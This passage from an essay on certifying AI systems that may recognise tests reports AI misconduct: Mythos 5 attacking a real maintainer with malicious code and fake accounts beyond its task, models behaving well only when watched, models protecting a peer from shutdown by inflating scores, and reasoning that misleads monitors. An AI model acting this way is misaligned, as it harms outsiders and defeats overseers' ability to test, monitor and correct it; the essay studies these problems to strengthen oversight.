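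Suppose the system recognises a share a of the trial runs as tests and never fails in those, but fails at a rate u in the other runs and in real use. The trial then measures a failure rate of only (1 − a)u. After 2,995 runs without a failure, the upper confidence bound on u depends heavily on a.

| Share of trial runs recognised as tests | Upper bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
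| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | None |

If the system recognises 90% of runs, a trial ten times as long would restore the original bound. If it recognises all of them, no number of runs will help. The tester usually doesn't know what fraction the system recognises, and can't infer it from a trial with no failures. But a system that recognises every test still gives a fair result if it behaves as it would have anyway.

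### Heparin and the people in the supply chain

People who make and sell drug ingredients can cheat, even though a tablet can't. Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines. In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients who received it had sudden allergic-type reactions, and some suffered a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The FDA counted 81 reported deaths that involved such reactions, though it could not establish that heparin caused every one. Baxter, a leading supplier, recalled its heparin.

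The contaminated heparin had passed the standard tests, including the official potency test, which measured how well a sample slowed the clotting of sheep plasma. Somebody in the Chinese supply chain had apparently diluted the heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, which also slows clotting and is an altered form of a cheap substance from animal cartilage. In some batches it made up a fifth or more of the material. Chemists identified it with nuclear magnetic resonance and capillary electrophoresis, which can distinguish it from heparin. In 2008 the FDA asked companies to use both methods, and the US Pharmacopeia, which sets official drug standards, soon required them.

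The valsartan impurity was an accident, but investigators suspected that someone chose the heparin adulterant because it would pass the test. Strictly speaking, the heparin case violates the fourth premise, because the adulterant was the same in the laboratory and in the patient but the test could not distinguish it from heparin. A factory that follows its procedures only while inspectors are in the building violates the third premise.

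Data integrity rules partly guard against people like that. The FDA expects every record to be attributable to a person, legible, made at the time of the work, original and accurate. Computer systems keep an audit trail of changes so that an analyst cannot delete a bad result unnoticed. These rules work because falsifying a record leaves traces and the culprit can lose a job or go to prison. They cannot make a model behave the same way in a test as in use, so a trial's records could satisfy every rule and still describe unrepresentative behaviour.

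Draft Annex 22 also states that staff who have had access to the test data should not help to train the model. Where a company cannot keep the two groups apart, a colleague who hasn't had access should work alongside those who have. Test questions for language models usually leak by accident, when developers train on web pages that contain them. If half the questions in a trial have leaked and the model has memorised the right answers, the measured failure rate will be about half the true rate.

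The assistant's trial questions come from private telephone calls, so they are probably new to the model. But running the trial on a hosted model sends all 5,300 to the supplier, and the 200 questions that the health service repeats every day are even more exposed. The contract should forbid the supplier to train on any of these questions, and each new trial needs new ones. New questions solve the problem of leaks, but a model can still recognise the style of a test without having seen any of its questions.

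### What models notice

In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later tested whether newer models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at sabotage, but all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

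A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and one that notices may not change its behaviour. There is less evidence on whether noticing changes behaviour. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task by taking a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds, a tester who made the test that obvious would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. In the earlier formula, this is equivalent to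 the model recognising 79% of runs as tests and never cheating in those.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a tester cannot use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

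### The incident at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well models could break into a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the test ran without the safeguards used on general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no part in the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), nobody approved the code. AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

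The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the task from just before the attack, this time with a simulated internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary that periodically replaces a model's history during long tasks, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real.

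After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16 edits in place it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25. Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm someone. (The gap depended partly on the wording. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed it.)

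This matters for certification even if the model does not recognise the test. A tester who asked Mythos 5 about its limits would have heard the right answers, but asking a model what it would do is a poor way to sample its behaviour in the middle of a long, frustrating task.

Broader tests can also miss such behaviour. Anthropic's system card had reported that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in the company's alignment tests. AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a defined target, and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The table gives results for six of the eight models.

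| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Little: it suspected a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | In 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 153 of 200 runs reached the model's length limit |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | It suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
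| Opus 5.5 | 0% | As for Mythos 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | It mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm, as its reason for stopping |

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of suspicion. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than in real use, because it believes nobody can get hurt. A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment may behave better. GPT-6 Astra's 32% could therefore be too high, and Opus 5.5's zero could be too low. If each of the 100 challenges is counted once, a result of zero would normally give an upper bound of about 3%. For Opus 5.5, that bound may apply only to situations that look like tests.

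According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that those models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. Anthropic had also found in September that newer models did less harm in a replica of separate incidents, but was cautious about generalising from a simulation. Both explanations may be partly right, but the published results do not show how much each contributed.

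AISI advises against ignoring bad behaviour by a model that believes it is in a simulation, because models sometimes believe the same thing in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that puts this at 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. At that rate, an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day would give 76 of them to real people it took to be simulated.

### Could a system pass both validation and monitoring?

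Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, argues that it could. He is developing a system in which several language models rate political statements and another combines their ratings. He starts from experiments by Potter and colleagues at two Californian universities, who gave seven models tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. Nobody had told the seven models to protect it, but every one did so in some way, for instance by inflating its scores or interfering with the shutdown. Some complied only while they appeared to be monitored. Potter and colleagues call this behaviour peer-preservation, without making any claim about the models' motives.

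Dietrich points out that validating computer systems in regulated industries assumes that they behave in production as they do under test. A component that can detect monitoring could behave well while monitored, and so pass both the initial validation and the later checks.

The experiments show that current models can behave this way in scenarios built to give them the opportunity, but not that a component of a working, regulated system does. Dietrich acknowledges that his analysis of his own system is theoretical and that he has not yet measured the behaviour there. His argument also assumes that the component can tell which of its outputs somebody will check. His conclusion that checking random samples is "structurally insufficient" is therefore too strong. If the health service stores every answer and picks its sample at random the next day, the model cannot tell from a question whether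 a pharmacist will read the answer. The argument does apply to monitoring that the model can detect from its input, such as a test account whose name it can see.

He proposes running identical inputs with and without an explicit sign of monitoring, and treating a significant difference as a failed validation. Peralice's experiment used this design and shows that the method can find an effect. But the method needs failures to be fairly common. A tester would need about 23,500 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that the assistant's failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% when the sign is absent. And if the model recognises both versions as tests, it may behave equally well in both.

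### Three ways to restore the premise

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's methods for doing this. When AISI applied them, a more realistic set-up made Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 less likely to consider that they might be in a test. The improvement may not last as models get better at spotting flaws. AIAIAI.FYI warns that inconsistent tool responses or data can reveal a test, and AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model so often recognised the simulation.

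Sampling from real use avoids the need to imitate it. In 2014 American researchers measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesel cars on the road and found far more pollution than in the laboratory. The cars' software was detecting the official test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour of the language model Mythos Preview emerged only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after the company's initial review.

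The health service can do the same with the assistant's logs. Suppose pharmacists found one excessive dose in the 5,300 trial answers and then 15 in a random sample of 5,300 answers from public use. If the true rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 2,000 comparisons. The service would then know that the trial was unrepresentative, but not whether the model had recognised it as a test or the public was asking harder questions. This evidence comes only after users have received the answers, though a gradual release limits the harm.

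Monitoring real use also depends on recognising failures, and a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor should therefore give little weight to the system's explanations and check its actions against the facts, as the dose-checking program does.

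The third response is to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks whether it treats a situation as a test, suppress that pattern and run the test again. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The rate rose above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other patterns, or random ones as a control, had much smaller effects. This suggests that the ordinary audit made the model look somewhat better than it was.

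Suppression gives a corrected estimate only if it removes all the model's awareness of being tested and changes nothing else, and researchers cannot yet show that it does either. Like most methods for measuring rare failures, it also requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

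### How much a certificate loses

The loss is small for the assistant. Its trial uses real callers' questions, one at a time, in their own words and on the public servers, so a model has little to recognise as long as nothing identifies the test account. Most wrong doses are also mistakes rather than deliberate. A model that suspects a test might check the leaflet more carefully, but it doesn't learn the right dose by suspecting a test. If a short program compares every dose with the leaflet, that check works the same way in a test and in use. The certificate should record how the service chose the trial questions, and the service should confirm the result soon after release with a random sample of real answers.

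A general-purpose agent is much harder to certify. Its tasks can last for hours, and a tester has to simulate websites, accounts and people well enough that they still seem real when the model investigates them. The worst behaviour may appear only after other approaches have failed. It may also be something the model chooses to do, and such a choice is more likely than a dosing error to depend on whether the model thinks anyone is watching. A bad test result is still good evidence of a problem, but if the model often suspects it is being tested, a clean result is weak evidence that it will behave safely in use.

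For such a system, a certifier can put more trust in limits on what the agent is able to do. A claim that it cannot reach the open internet, or cannot send a payment without a person's approval, rests on controls that engineers can test separately, whatever the model believes about its situation. AISI took this approach to its own tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened control of internet access and began to monitor runs in real time before it resumed its riskiest evaluations. These limits also make an agent less useful, and they don't establish how it will use the access it still has.
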